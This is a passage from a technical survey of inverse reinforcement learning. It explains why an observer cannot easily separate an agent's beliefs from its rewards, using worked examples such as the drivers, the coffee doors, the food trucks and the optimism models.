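Under the choice formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), which here equals π(a | s) · exp(V(s)/σ). The factor exp(V(s)/σ) is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized, and the agent chooses each action with probability π(a | s).

We still have to check that the agent would value states according to V. For a noisily rational agent of this kind, the value of a state is σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), a smoothed version of the value of its best action. Substituting the Q above gives V(s), because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. Cao and colleagues also prove that no other value function solves the equation, so each choice of V corresponds to one reward function.

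They take the transition probabilities to be the real ones, but this algebra doesn't require that, so the observer can choose the agent's beliefs as freely as V. With 10 states and 3 actions, a reward function contains 30 numbers. The policy supplies only 20, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The 10 numbers left free are the values of V. If the beliefs are unknown too, each of the 30 state-action pairs has its own probability distribution over 10 next states. Each distribution adds 9 unknowns, for a total of 270 more.

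The easiest choice is V = 0 everywhere. The reward is then σ log π(a | s), so the actions the agent is more likely to take in a state have higher rewards there. The agent's beliefs drop out of the formula because it doesn't care where it ends up. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator and point out that it fits the observed behaviour perfectly.

### Why equivalent rewards come apart

Two reward functions that fit equally well can predict different behaviour once the dynamics change. Rawat and Rust state this for the potential shaping described earlier. Suppose the observer's reward differs from the true one by

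h(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · h(s′)

where h is any function of the state. We can think of the second term as a charge for taking the action, and of the first as a refund on reaching a state. Under the dynamics p, the agent expects the refund to match the charge, so the additions don't affect its choices. If the dynamics change to λ, the charge stays the same but the agent now expects a different refund. The mismatch acts like an extra reward for the action, of

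γ Σₛ′ [λ(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)] · h(s′)

Suppose h is 2 in one state and 0 everywhere else, γ is 0.9, and some action always leads to the state with h = 2. The observer's model subtracts 1.8 from the reward for that action, and reaching the state offsets the subtraction. If the world changes so that the action no longer leads there, the model still subtracts 1.8 but nothing offsets it, so the model undervalues the action by 1.8.

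A false belief causes the same kind of mismatch without any change in the world. Suppose a driver can go home by the motorway or by a longer road and doesn't care which she uses. Getting home on time is worth 2 to her and getting home late is worth 0, with σ = 1 and γ = 0.9. She is certain that the motorway is shut and would make her late, and that the longer road will get her home on time. The longer road is therefore worth 1.8 to her and the motorway 0, so she takes the longer road 86 per cent of the time.

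The motorway is actually open, and either road would get her home on time. Suppose the observer knows this, and even knows how much she values being on time. Under the real dynamics both roads lead to the same future, so the observer can explain the log-odds of 1.8 only by a liking for the longer road. More generally, an observer who has the agent's value function right but uses the real dynamics p instead of its beliefs p̂ gets the reward for each action wrong by

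γ Σₛ′ [p̂(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)] · V(s′)

The error in the inferred reward is the discounted value the agent expects from the action, minus what it should expect. Excessive optimism about an action therefore looks like a liking for it, and excessive pessimism looks like a dislike. The error grows with how wrong the belief is and how much the agent has at stake.

The wrong reward still makes some correct predictions. If the government puts a toll worth 1 unit on the longer road, the true explanation and the observer's both predict that the driver will take that road 69 per cent of the time. Rawat and Rust cite results showing that some predictions about changed conditions are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour. But if the driver hears on the radio that the motorway is open, she will use the two roads equally often, while the observer will still expect her to take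 the longer one 86 per cent of the time.

Econometricians often get a unique answer by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption leads to wrong rewards even when the model fits perfectly. Even a correct assumption can give a wrong answer. In the driver's case, if the observer correctly sets the reward for the longer road to 0, the inferred reward for the motorway is −1.8, when it should also be 0. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent in a second environment with sufficiently different dynamics can also determine the reward, up to a constant, but the observer has to know what the agent expects in both environments.

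### Agents who might fail in any way

False beliefs are only one reason people don't get what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person without assuming anything about how that person goes wrong. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and other limitations. The observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy, and tries to work out which planner and reward function produced that policy.

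They first show that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. The observer also has no safe policy to follow when acting on the person's behalf. For any policy the observer chooses, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. More observation can't help, since the observer already knows everything the person would do.

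Theorems like this usually lose their force once we prefer simple explanations to complicated ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. They then give three absurd explanations that are all very simple by this measure:

- The person wants nothing, and has a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward.
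- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

We can build each of these absurd explanations from the policy with a few lines of code. Any explanation that fits can be run to produce the policy, so adding those few lines to it gives an absurd explanation of almost the same length. No explanation that fits can therefore be much shorter than the absurd ones, even if the shortest way to describe someone's behaviour is to describe their real wants and plans. An absurd explanation can use that description to compute the policy and then discard the wants.

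A second result of this kind comes from negating both the reward and the planner in the true explanation. The person then wants the opposite and is correspondingly bad at getting it. The policy is the same and the program is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an Alice who wants money and plays well from an Alice who wants to lose money and plays terribly.

These results depend on the programming language, because in a sufficiently odd language the true explanation could be the shortest program. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as flipping a sign or finding the largest of several numbers take only short programs. They also conjecture that the true explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because an accurate account of human bias would need so much detail and people have long failed to find a simple one.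 Even if the conjecture is false, the true explanation would be only about as simple as the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity still wouldn't be enough to pick it out.

An observer could exclude all the strange planners by assuming that the agent is noisily rational. But if its beliefs are unrestricted, nearly the same problem returns. Take any single choice and any reward function whose best and worst outcomes are far enough apart. For each action, give the agent a conditional belief that mixes these two outcomes so that

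EU(a) = k + σ log P(a)

where P(a) is the observed frequency of the action and k is a constant. The agent will then choose with exactly the observed frequencies. "Far enough apart" means a gap of at least σ times the log of the ratio between the highest and the lowest frequency. For the two doors, this is the minimum preference of 2 found above. So a reasonable planner with arbitrary beliefs fits almost as many reward functions as an arbitrary planner does.

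### Mixing probability into utility

A subtler problem can arise even when the agent is rational and not mistaken. Probability and utility can be mixed into each other without changing any of an agent's decisions. *Policy Alignment*, an essay on what AI systems should learn from people, credits Vladimir Nesov with exploring this, but Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker had discovered it earlier.

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent ranks propositions by how good they would be as news. The value of a proposition is the average utility of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities, and an action is a proposition that the agent can make true. Measure utilities from the agent's overall average, so that this average is 0. Then choose a number c, small enough that 1 + cU(w) is positive in every world w, and replace the agent's probabilities and utilities with

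P′(w) = P(w) · (1 + cU(w))

U′(w) = U(w) / (1 + cU(w))

The product of probability and utility in each world stays the same. If a proposition had value x before, its value is now x / (1 + cx). This expression always increases with x, so the ranking of propositions doesn't change. Here is the result for three worlds and c = 1/2:

| World | First agent: probability | First agent: utility | Second agent: probability | Second agent: utility |
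|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Best | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Suppose an action would rule out the worst world and do nothing else. The first agent values this action at 1/2 and the second at 2/5, and both rank it between the best world and the middle one. But conditional on taking the action, the first agent believes it has a 1/2 chance of ending up in the best world, while the second believes the chance is 3/5.

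The differences can be much larger. With c = 0.99, the worst world has a probability of 1 in 300 and a utility of −100. An agent that thinks a disaster is quite likely and moderately bad therefore ranks all its options the same way as an agent that is almost certain no disaster will happen but would find one terrible.

This freedom has limits that don't appear in the poker example. Mixing never changes the ranking of the worlds themselves, so it can't turn a coffee drinker into a tea drinker. If utilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound, only c = 0 keeps every probability positive, and the freedom disappears. Mixing also changes the size of the gaps between options, so an observer with a correct noise model could in principle detect it from how often a noisily rational agent makes mistakes.

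*Policy Alignment* concludes that a helpful AI system doesn't need to separate people's beliefs from their desires. It could choose whatever action people would want it to take, judged by their own probabilities and utilities, and that choice is the same however the two are mixed. One commenter objected that an AI system that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy you the ticket, even if you think the ticket is a waste of money. The essay's author replied that you would want this only if you had reason to trust the system's beliefs about lotteries. They disagree about whose beliefs a helper should use, but the commenter's view does require separating beliefs from desires, because the system would have to act on your desires without relying on your beliefs.

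### How far ordinary assumptions go

Mindermann and Armstrong accept that people infer each other's wants every day and often agree about them. Since their theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how others reason, and that people could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

The two-door example illustrates how much such assumptions can help. Suppose that 80 per cent of people prefer coffee and the rest prefer tea, and that every preference has a strength of 2. Suppose also that 90 per cent know where the drinks are, that the other 10 per cent are certain of the wrong location, and that people's beliefs about the location are independent of which drink they prefer. We watch someone open A about 88 per cent of the time over many choices.

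If the coffee really is behind A, this person is either a coffee drinker who knows where it is (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or a tea drinker who is mistaken (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). The assumptions work well here, giving a probability of 0.72 / 0.74, or 97 per cent, that the person prefers coffee.

If the coffee is behind B, the person is either a tea drinker who knows this (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18) or a coffee drinker who is mistaken (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). The observer now gives tea a probability of 69 per cent, and would guess wrong about every mistaken coffee drinker. In general, the observer favours a mistake over an unusual taste as the explanation only if mistakes are more common than the taste.

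This is why Romeo is an easy case. Hardly anyone would rather die than live with the person they love, while mistaking a drugged woman for a dead one is understandable. Alice is a harder case, since wanting to please Bob is not especially rare. Tastes in drinks, roads or scenery vary so much that knowing what most people like often won't reveal a mistake.

Another natural assumption is that people learn from experience. A coffee drinker who keeps finding tea behind A should soon try B. If the drinks stay where they are and someone still opens A after a hundred mornings, they probably like tea. In the poker example, if Alice's estimate of Bob's hand goes up after he shows strong cards and down after he shows weak ones, an observer has reason to treat the estimate as a belief about his cards.

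But this works only for people who see that they were wrong and get a second try, which Romeo doesn't. The driver who is certain that the motorway is shut still takes it on about one trip in seven, so she would soon find out that it is open. If getting home on time were worth 10 to her instead of 2, she would take it only about once in 8,000 trips. She would probably never discover her mistake, and her hundredth trip on the longer road would be hardly any better evidence that she likes the scenery than her first.

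## How to represent what the agent expects

To model an agent's beliefs separately from its wants, an observer has to decide which beliefs to record. An agent chooses by comparing what it expects from each action. A single forecast of what will happen doesn't contain that comparison, though an observer can often get one just by asking the agent.

### One forecast or one for each action

Suppose an agent facing the two doors is sure that it will get coffee. As before, x and y are its probabilities of getting coffee if it opens A and if it opens B. Its overall forecast averages the two, weighted by how likely it thinks it is to open each door:

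P(coffee) = P(A) · x + P(B) · y

If the agent fully intends to open A, then P(A) = 1 and the forecast equals x. The observer learns that x = 1 but learns nothing about y. The agent may expect either tea or coffee behind B, so for a coffee drinker the log-odds of A, (x − y)D, could be anything from 0 to D.

The forecast also depends on what the agent wants. Suppose a coffee drinker (D = 2) and a tea drinker (D = −2) are both certain that the coffee is behind door A and the tea behind door B. If they know their own habits, the coffee drinker forecasts an 88 per cent chance of getting coffee, and the tea drinker a 12 per cent chance. Their beliefs about the doors are identical, so an observer who treated these forecasts as beliefs about the world would mistake a difference in taste for a difference in belief.

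An agent can even forecast perfectly while holding a badly wrong conditional belief. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, imagine a tribe that prays before dawn every day because it is certain that the sun won't rise otherwise. The tribe correctly forecasts a sunrise every morning, but it is wrong about what would happen if it didn't pray. In the paper's numerical version, the tribe expects a utility of 9 from praying and 0 from not praying. An observer who checks only the forecast will find no false belief, and may conclude that the tribe enjoys getting up early to pray.

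### Where the mistake sits

Recording a belief for every action in every state takes a lot of numbers, so most models derive these beliefs from something simpler. Suppose a woman goes out for coffee. Her favourite bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, and she goes to a fast-food place instead. She may think the building is locked today, which is a mistake about the current state. She may know it is open but think the passage leads somewhere else, which is a mistake about the dynamics. Or she may never have thought of walking through a building. She takes the same route in each case, but seeing someone come out of the building would correct her belief about the lock and not her belief about where the passage goes.

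A belief about the current state takes the fewest numbers to describe. With 10 states and 3 actions, it needs 9, against 270 for unrestricted beliefs about the dynamics. In the two-door example, the single number q gives the agent's expectation for both doors. But this belief changes whenever the agent sees something, so the observer needs to know what the agent could see and to assume a starting belief and a rule for updating it. This is the natural choice when something is hidden and the observer knows what the agent has seen, for example when a driver is known to have missed the traffic news.

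The usual framework is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent gets clues about the state and acts on the resulting probabilities. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) fits such a model to an agent foraging for rewards and recovers parameters close to the agent's own. The agent may also be wrong about how its environment works, for example by assuming that a location's reward rate drifts when it is fixed, or that two unrelated sources of reward rise and fall together. The observer can detect such a mistaken belief only if the candidate models include it. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to continuous movement and infers both the reward and the dynamics the agent assumes, though its test used a simulated agent. Beliefs about the state usually depend on assumed dynamics, because an agent tracking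 something out of sight needs some idea of how it moves.

Separate beliefs about the dynamics are the natural choice for modelling someone who sees the whole screen but misjudges what unfamiliar controls do. To fit these beliefs, Reddy and colleagues need the real dynamics and recordings of people doing tasks with known rewards. They also assume that the person's beliefs stay the same throughout, which suits someone with some practice better than a beginner. One task isn't enough, they warn, because the fitted dynamics may simply predict the best possible next state whatever the person does. Tasks with different goals reduce this problem because the same beliefs have to explain behaviour in all of them.

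Reddy and colleagues also try a narrower model, in which a person expects each action to do what one of the available actions, or a mixture of them, actually does. This model can represent someone who confuses left and right, but not the driver who wrongly thinks the motorway is shut. Both roads would get her home on time, so no mixture of the available actions would make her late.

Another way to restrict beliefs about the dynamics is to assume that the agent is right about correlations but may be wrong about causes. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (Ellis and Thysen, 2021) describes a doctor choosing treatments for Alzheimer's disease. Suppose she believes that treatment affects plaque in the brain, and that only plaque affects health. She takes the figures for each link from her patients' records and combines them.

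Suppose half her patients took a new drug and half took an old one. The new drug leaves 90 per cent of patients with little plaque, and the old one leaves 50 per cent. Across both drugs, 80 per cent of patients with little plaque stay well, compared with 40 per cent of patients with more plaque. She predicts that 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76 per cent of patients will stay well on the new drug, and 60 per cent on the old one. If plaque accompanies the disease without causing it, the rates she started from could all be accurate and the drugs still equally good, with 68 per cent of patients staying well on each.

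Ellis and Thysen prove that an analyst can infer the causal chains in the doctor's model from how often she picks each treatment out of many different sets. To test whether plaque matters to her, the analyst looks at pairs of treatments for which plaque is statistically unrelated to everything else. If she is always indifferent between the two, every path from treatment to health in her model goes through plaque. The analyst also learns how much she values good health over bad, measured in units of noise. In practice, few observers could vary an agent's options so freely. An observer would also need the doctor's records, which depend on her earlier prescriptions.

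### Things the agent doesn't notice

The woman who never thinks of walking through a building has an incomplete mental model of the city. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) calls such a simplified model a construal. A construal has the same states, actions and utilities as the real task, but leaves out some causes and effects.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), the source of the bakery example, describes a model that infers a person's reward and construal together. It is tested on mazes in which some walls have lighter squares that people can walk through. One simulated walker prefers the pink goal to the yellow one but doesn't realise that the lighter squares are open. It sees a route to pink in only one of three mazes, so it goes to yellow in the other two. From these routes, a standard IRL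 model infers with high confidence that the walker prefers yellow. Under the joint model, a preference for pink plus ignorance of the openings explains all three routes. When 100 people watched the same routes, their judgements were much closer to the joint model's than to the standard model's. The maze where the walker reaches pink is essential, because in the other two it would go to yellow whichever goal it preferred.

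In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) predict which objects a person will notice. They score each possible construal, a simplified picture of the situation that includes only some objects, by how well a plan based on it would actually turn out, minus one point for each object included. They then add a bias towards or away from noticing each kind of object. In their simplified driving task, a car on ice has a 40 per cent chance of slipping sideways. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses one of two icy patches, and a driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting parked cars.

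In one experiment, the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers, which differed between drivers, were estimated from 125 drives each, with the rewards treated as known. The estimates were more accurate for biases about traffic cones, where a collision loses 10 points, than for biases about parked cars, where it loses 100. Parked cars matter so much that drivers tend to notice them whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their behaviour.

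An attention model suits a crowded scene where the person can see everything but can't think about all of it. Because the model only leaves out parts of the scene, it can't represent a belief in a roadblock that isn't there.

### Actions and events with probability zero

Textbooks usually define a conditional probability as a ratio:

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

If the agent is certain that it will open A, it gives opening B probability zero, so its probability of getting coffee given that it opens B is 0/0, which is undefined. Yet it presumably decided against B because of what it expected to find there. For actions, the observer can avoid this problem by directly recording what the agent expects to happen if it takes each one, as the choice formula requires.

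The same problem arises when the agent learns something it had ruled out. Suppose the host might have put tea behind both doors, but the agent is certain that the coffee is behind A. It opens A and finds tea. Its new probability that the coffee is behind B is 0/0, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what it should now believe, and the observer can't predict what it will do next.

Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, traces one solution to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. They took conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from unconditional ones. With a finite number of possibilities, a conditional probability system gives a full set of probabilities for every piece of evidence E that isn't a contradiction. It always gives E itself probability 1, and it satisfies a chain rule: if G is part of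 F, and F is part of E, then

P(G | E) = P(G | F) · P(F | E)

When P(F | E) is positive, dividing both sides by it gives the usual ratio for P(G | F). When P(F | E) is zero, both sides are zero for any value of P(G | F), so the system has to specify P(G | F) separately.

*Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) proves that every conditional probability system is equivalent to an ordered list of beliefs. The agent uses the first belief on the list that gives the evidence a positive probability, and updates it by Bayes' rule. In the paper's example, someone is certain that a coin will land on heads or tails. If it doesn't, she expects it to have landed on its edge, most likely on the thick part rather than a worn part. If the evidence rules that out too, she believes it landed on one of two marked spots.

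| Result | Before the toss | Told it isn't heads or tails | Told it isn't the thick edge either | Told it is a marked spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thick edge | 0 | 7/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Worn edge | 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| First marked spot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Second marked spot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

People may not revise their beliefs this neatly. In a more general model by the economist Pietro Ortoleva, the agent also considers how plausible it initially found each belief. Suppose it gives the edge belief a weight of 1/3 and the marked-spot belief a weight of 1/6. When it learns that the coin missed both faces and the thick edge, it multiplies each weight by the probability that belief gave to this outcome. The marked-spot belief scores higher, at 1/6 × 1 against 1/3 × 1/8, so the agent becomes certain of a marked spot. If it had learned only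 that the coin missed the faces, it would have considered a marked spot impossible. Together, these two responses break the chain rule, so no conditional probability system can represent them.

An agent's choices before a surprise don't reveal its fallback beliefs, because those beliefs apply only after something it had ruled out happens. Someone who is certain that a coin will land heads or tails doesn't care whether a bet also pays $1,000 if the coin lands on its edge, until she hears that it did. In a related model, lexicographic probability, the agent uses its fallback beliefs to break ties, so it would prefer the bet with the extra prize from the start. An observer who infers rewards from choices made after a surprise has to assume that the surprise changed only the agent's beliefs. Dominiak and colleagues' representation allows the agent's attitude to risk to change too, unless the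 observer adds an axiom that rules this out.

Halpern and colleagues apply conditional probability systems to beliefs about causes. In their example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras, certain that it will reduce the cobra population. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But local people start breeding cobras to collect the bounty, some of the snakes escape, and his actual utility is −5. This outcome contradicts his original belief, so he adopts a fallback belief that allows for breeding. Still wanting fewer snakes, he cancels the bounty. The praying tribe would also revise its beliefs if it missed a prayer and saw the sun rise, but it never misses one, so an observer never sees it act on its fallback beliefs.

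### Softening certainty

A simpler solution is to replace the agent's probability of 1 with 1 − ε, for a small ε, and share ε among the other possibilities. No possibility then has probability zero, so Bayes' rule always works.

The observer still has to decide how to divide ε among the coin's four unusual results. If each gets ε/4, someone who learns that the coin landed on neither face will give each of the four a probability of 1/4, however small ε is. To get nearly the same beliefs as in the table, the observer must make the marked spots far less likely than the edges, for example by giving the edges a total probability of ε and the spots ε². So softening also commits the observer to a fallback belief, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

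High stakes can make a small ε matter. Suppose the observer considers an agent certain of an action's outcome, but the model has the agent give a disaster a 1 per cent probability. If the disaster would be 500 units of noise worse than the expected outcome, this lowers the action's expected utility by 5 units, enough to make the modelled agent choose an otherwise equal alternative 99 per cent of the time. The higher the stakes, the smaller ε has to be for the model to behave like an agent that is certain.

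Softening the agent's beliefs doesn't help if the observer also assumes that the agent always takes the better option. Suppose a coffee drinker who is certain that the coffee is behind door A opens A 99 times and B once. Under strict optimality, a coffee drinker with this belief would never open B, so the record has zero likelihood. A tea drinker with the same belief would always open B, so the record has zero likelihood for that agent too. The observer can't compare the two explanations because their likelihood ratio is 0/0. Reducing the agent's belief from 1 to 0.99 doesn't change this, since A is still the better door for a coffee drinker.

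The observer has to allow for slips in the choice itself. If the agent takes the worse option 1 per cent of the time, the likelihood of the record is 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.004, for the coffee drinker and about 10⁻¹⁹⁸ for the tea drinker. The one unexpected action now hardly affects the comparison. A noisily rational choice model already allows for slips, but it gives them an extremely low probability when the stakes are high.

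An agent that considers every observation possible may still never learn the truth. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent believes that one of two actions succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both succeed half the time. After trying one action for a while, the agent concludes from the results that this is the worse one, so it switches to the other, and it keeps switching forever. An observer who assumed the agent's beliefs were fixed might think its preferences kept changing.

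### Beliefs that follow desires

So far we have mostly assumed that an observer can vary the agent's beliefs while holding its reward fixed. The attention model is a partial exception, because whether a driver notices the ice depends on how bad a crash would be. Optimism ties beliefs to desires more directly, because the more an optimist wants an outcome, the more likely she thinks it is.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, represent biases like this by changing the formula for long-run value, known as the Bellman equation. Their optimist replaces each real probability P(s′ | s, a) with one proportional to

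P(s′ | s, a) · exp(ω · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)])

and takes the action that looks best under the new probabilities. The number ω measures optimism. At zero the agent's beliefs are accurate, and below zero it is a pessimist. As ω grows, the agent becomes certain that each action will have its best possible result.

Suppose a fair coin toss pays either 1 or nothing. An agent with ω = 1 gives winning a probability of 73 per cent. If the prize is 2 instead, that probability rises to 88 per cent. An observer who revises the agent's reward must therefore also revise its beliefs, and can hold only ω fixed.

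Chan and colleagues instead represent the illusion of control by raising every real probability to a power n and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. With n = 2, an 80 per cent chance that a move goes as intended becomes 94 per cent. This distortion doesn't depend on the reward, so an observer can still vary n and the reward separately.

Researchers tested how well an observer could infer rewards from simulated people with several kinds of bias. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. Each of the 20 main test environments had 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. When the observer knew the person's exact bias, almost every kind of bias improved inference at some strength, compared with perfectly rational behaviour. With 30 steps of behaviour, optimism at ω = 3.16 gave the best results.

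An optimist's behavior can reveal more about its rewards than a rational agent's, as in a small grid of slippery ice where an agent loses 10 points if it falls into a hole and can reach two rewards of different sizes. In certain squares, a rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its move doesn't reveal which is larger. An optimist isn't worried about slipping, so it heads straight for the larger reward. But the comparison with rational agents used each bias at its most helpful strength, so it doesn't show that biased people are generally easier to learn from. The tests in a more realistic driving simulation used short-sighted planning rather than optimism.

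An observer who wrongly assumed that a biased person was noisily rational sometimes did worse than one who ignored the person's behaviour. An observer who ignores the behaviour gives the true reward function a probability of 1 in 64. With the wrong choice model, more evidence can make the observer confident in the wrong reward function and push the probability of the true one far below 1 in 64. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

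Some optimists and pessimists are impossible to detect from ordinary choices. *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility* (Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen, 2016) describes a pessimist who bets on whether it will rain more in northern or southern Ghana. As the prize for more rain in the north goes up, he thinks that outcome less likely, because he expects bad luck. His choices can still satisfy all of Savage's axioms and match those of someone whose beliefs don't depend on the prize.

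Suppose an ordinary agent thinks the north and the south are equally likely to get more rain. A bet gives her a prize with utility 3 if the north gets more rain and a prize with utility 1 if the south does, so its expected utility is 2. The pessimist's utilities for these prizes are the squares of hers, 9 and 1, and he gives the north a probability of 3/8. He values the bet at 9 × 3/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 4, the square of her value. If a better northern prize has a utility of 5 for her and 25 for him, he lowers his probability to 1/3, and the bet's expected utility is 3 for her and 9 for him. As long as his beliefs shift this way, he values every bet at the square of her value, so they rank all bets identically.

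An observer who assumes that beliefs don't depend on the stakes would assign the pessimist the ordinary agent's utilities and overestimate his aversion to risk. Dillenberger and colleagues suggest telling the two agents apart by also offering them lotteries with known odds. The ordinary agent is indifferent between the first bet on the rain and a fair coin toss for the same two prizes. The pessimist values the coin toss at (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and the bet at 4, so he prefers the toss. This method works only if he isn't also pessimistic about the coin.

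## Estimating beliefs and rewards together

After choosing how to represent an agent's beliefs, an observer still has to infer what those beliefs are, usually from the same behaviour it uses to infer what the agent wants. Researchers therefore often estimate both at once, by working out how well many different combinations of beliefs and rewards explain what the agent did. Very different combinations can fit the same behaviour, so every method also needs a further assumption to tell beliefs and rewards apart.

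### The joint procedure

A student leaves his office to buy lunch. He can see a Korean food truck in the nearer of two parking spots, but a building hides the other. He walks past the Korean truck and looks round the corner, where he finds a Lebanese truck. Then he walks back and buys Korean food. If we know that a Mexican truck sometimes parks there too, we might guess that he was hoping for Mexican.

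Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used scenes like this in their food-truck studies. They asked people what the student wanted and what he believed, and compared the answers with those of a Bayesian model. The general procedure has four steps:

1. List the possible reward functions and the possible beliefs, and give each pair a prior probability.
2. For each pair, solve the agent's planning problem, to find how often an agent with those wants and beliefs would take each action.
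3. Multiply together the probabilities of the actions the agent actually took. This gives the likelihood of the pair.
4. Multiply each likelihood by its prior and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. To get a distribution over rewards alone, add up the probabilities of all the pairs that share a reward function.

In symbols, with R for the reward function and b for the agent's initial beliefs,

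P(R, b | behaviour) ∝ P(R, b) · Πₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, R, b)

P(R | behaviour) = Σ_b P(R, b | behaviour)

Suppose the student's favourite food is worth 4 to him, his second choice 2 and his third 0. Walking between the two spots reduces his reward by 1, and the noise scale is 1. He is certain which truck is in the hidden spot, but we don't know whether he expects the Lebanese truck or the Mexican one. When he decides whether to look, he assumes he will then eat wherever seems best.

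Take a student who likes Mexican best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and who is certain that the Mexican truck is round the corner. Going there is worth 4 − 1 = 3 to him and eating Korean food straight away is worth 2, so he goes with a probability of 73 per cent. When he finds the Lebanese truck, eating there is worth 0 and going back for Korean food is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so he goes back with a probability of 73 per cent. The likelihood of this pair is 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.53. The same calculation for the other pairs gives this table:

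| Order of preference | Certain of Lebanese | Certain of Mexican |
|---|---|---|
| Korean, Lebanese, Mexican | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| Lebanese, Mexican, Korean | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | 0.087 | 0.534 |
| Mexican, Lebanese, Korean | 0.035 | 0.045 |

If all twelve pairs are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the student's favourite is Mexican is 61 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for Korean and 4 per cent for Lebanese, even though he never had the chance to eat Mexican food.

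The right-hand column contains the confident false beliefs. An observer who assumes the student knows where the trucks are gives this column a prior probability of zero. Korean then becomes the most probable favourite, at 55 per cent, with Mexican at 34. The observer can avoid this error while still thinking the student's mistake unlikely, because Mexican comes out ahead of Korean as long as the prior probability that the student expected the Mexican truck is above about 17 per cent.

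The example works because the student makes two decisions. Whether he goes to look depends on his expectations, but by the time he decides where to eat he has seen both trucks, so only his tastes and the walk matter. The observer has to assume that the student believes what he sees and that his tastes don't change on the way.

The procedure can't find an explanation that isn't on the list. If the student went round the corner to see whether a friend was there, the table above will still link the detour to food. Longer lists help but take more computing, since each pair requires solving a planning problem. According to *Inverse Rational Control*, a 2017 study by Baker and colleagues found its best-fitting model by a brute-force search over a grid of possibilities. Such a search is feasible when the hidden facts stay fixed until the agent sees them, as they do with parked trucks.

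### False beliefs and temptation

A person may also plan badly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer beliefs and rewards together with a person's weakness for temptation. They model temptation by dividing the utility of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, which gives nearby rewards disproportionate weight. A naive agent doesn't foresee that it will give in when it gets near a temptation, while a sophisticated agent does and may take a longer route to stay away.

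In their example, a woman crosses a small grid of streets to find lunch. She can choose from a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. She takes a long route to the café that avoids a doughnut shop and passes the noodle shop, which is closed. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues give every unknown an independent uniform prior over a limited range and calculate the probability of each combination on a grid. If the woman was confident that the noodle shop was open, a strong liking for noodles makes her route most probable. If she thought it was closed, her liking for noodles made no difference to her route, so her route is no evidence of how much she likes them. The result is a range of explanations that each pair a belief with a preference, weighted according to the priors.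 Because one walk can't separate beliefs from utilities, the separation in this design depends mostly on the assumption that they are independent beforehand.

Averaging over the unknowns also favours explanations that don't need precise values. In another episode, the person takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. For temptation to explain this, the café must be worth more to her than a doughnut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have resisted. If only a tenth of the possible utilities meet both conditions, the average likelihood of the temptation explanation is only 0.1, even if those utilities predict her route perfectly. The simpler explanation that she didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop fits a wider range of utilities.

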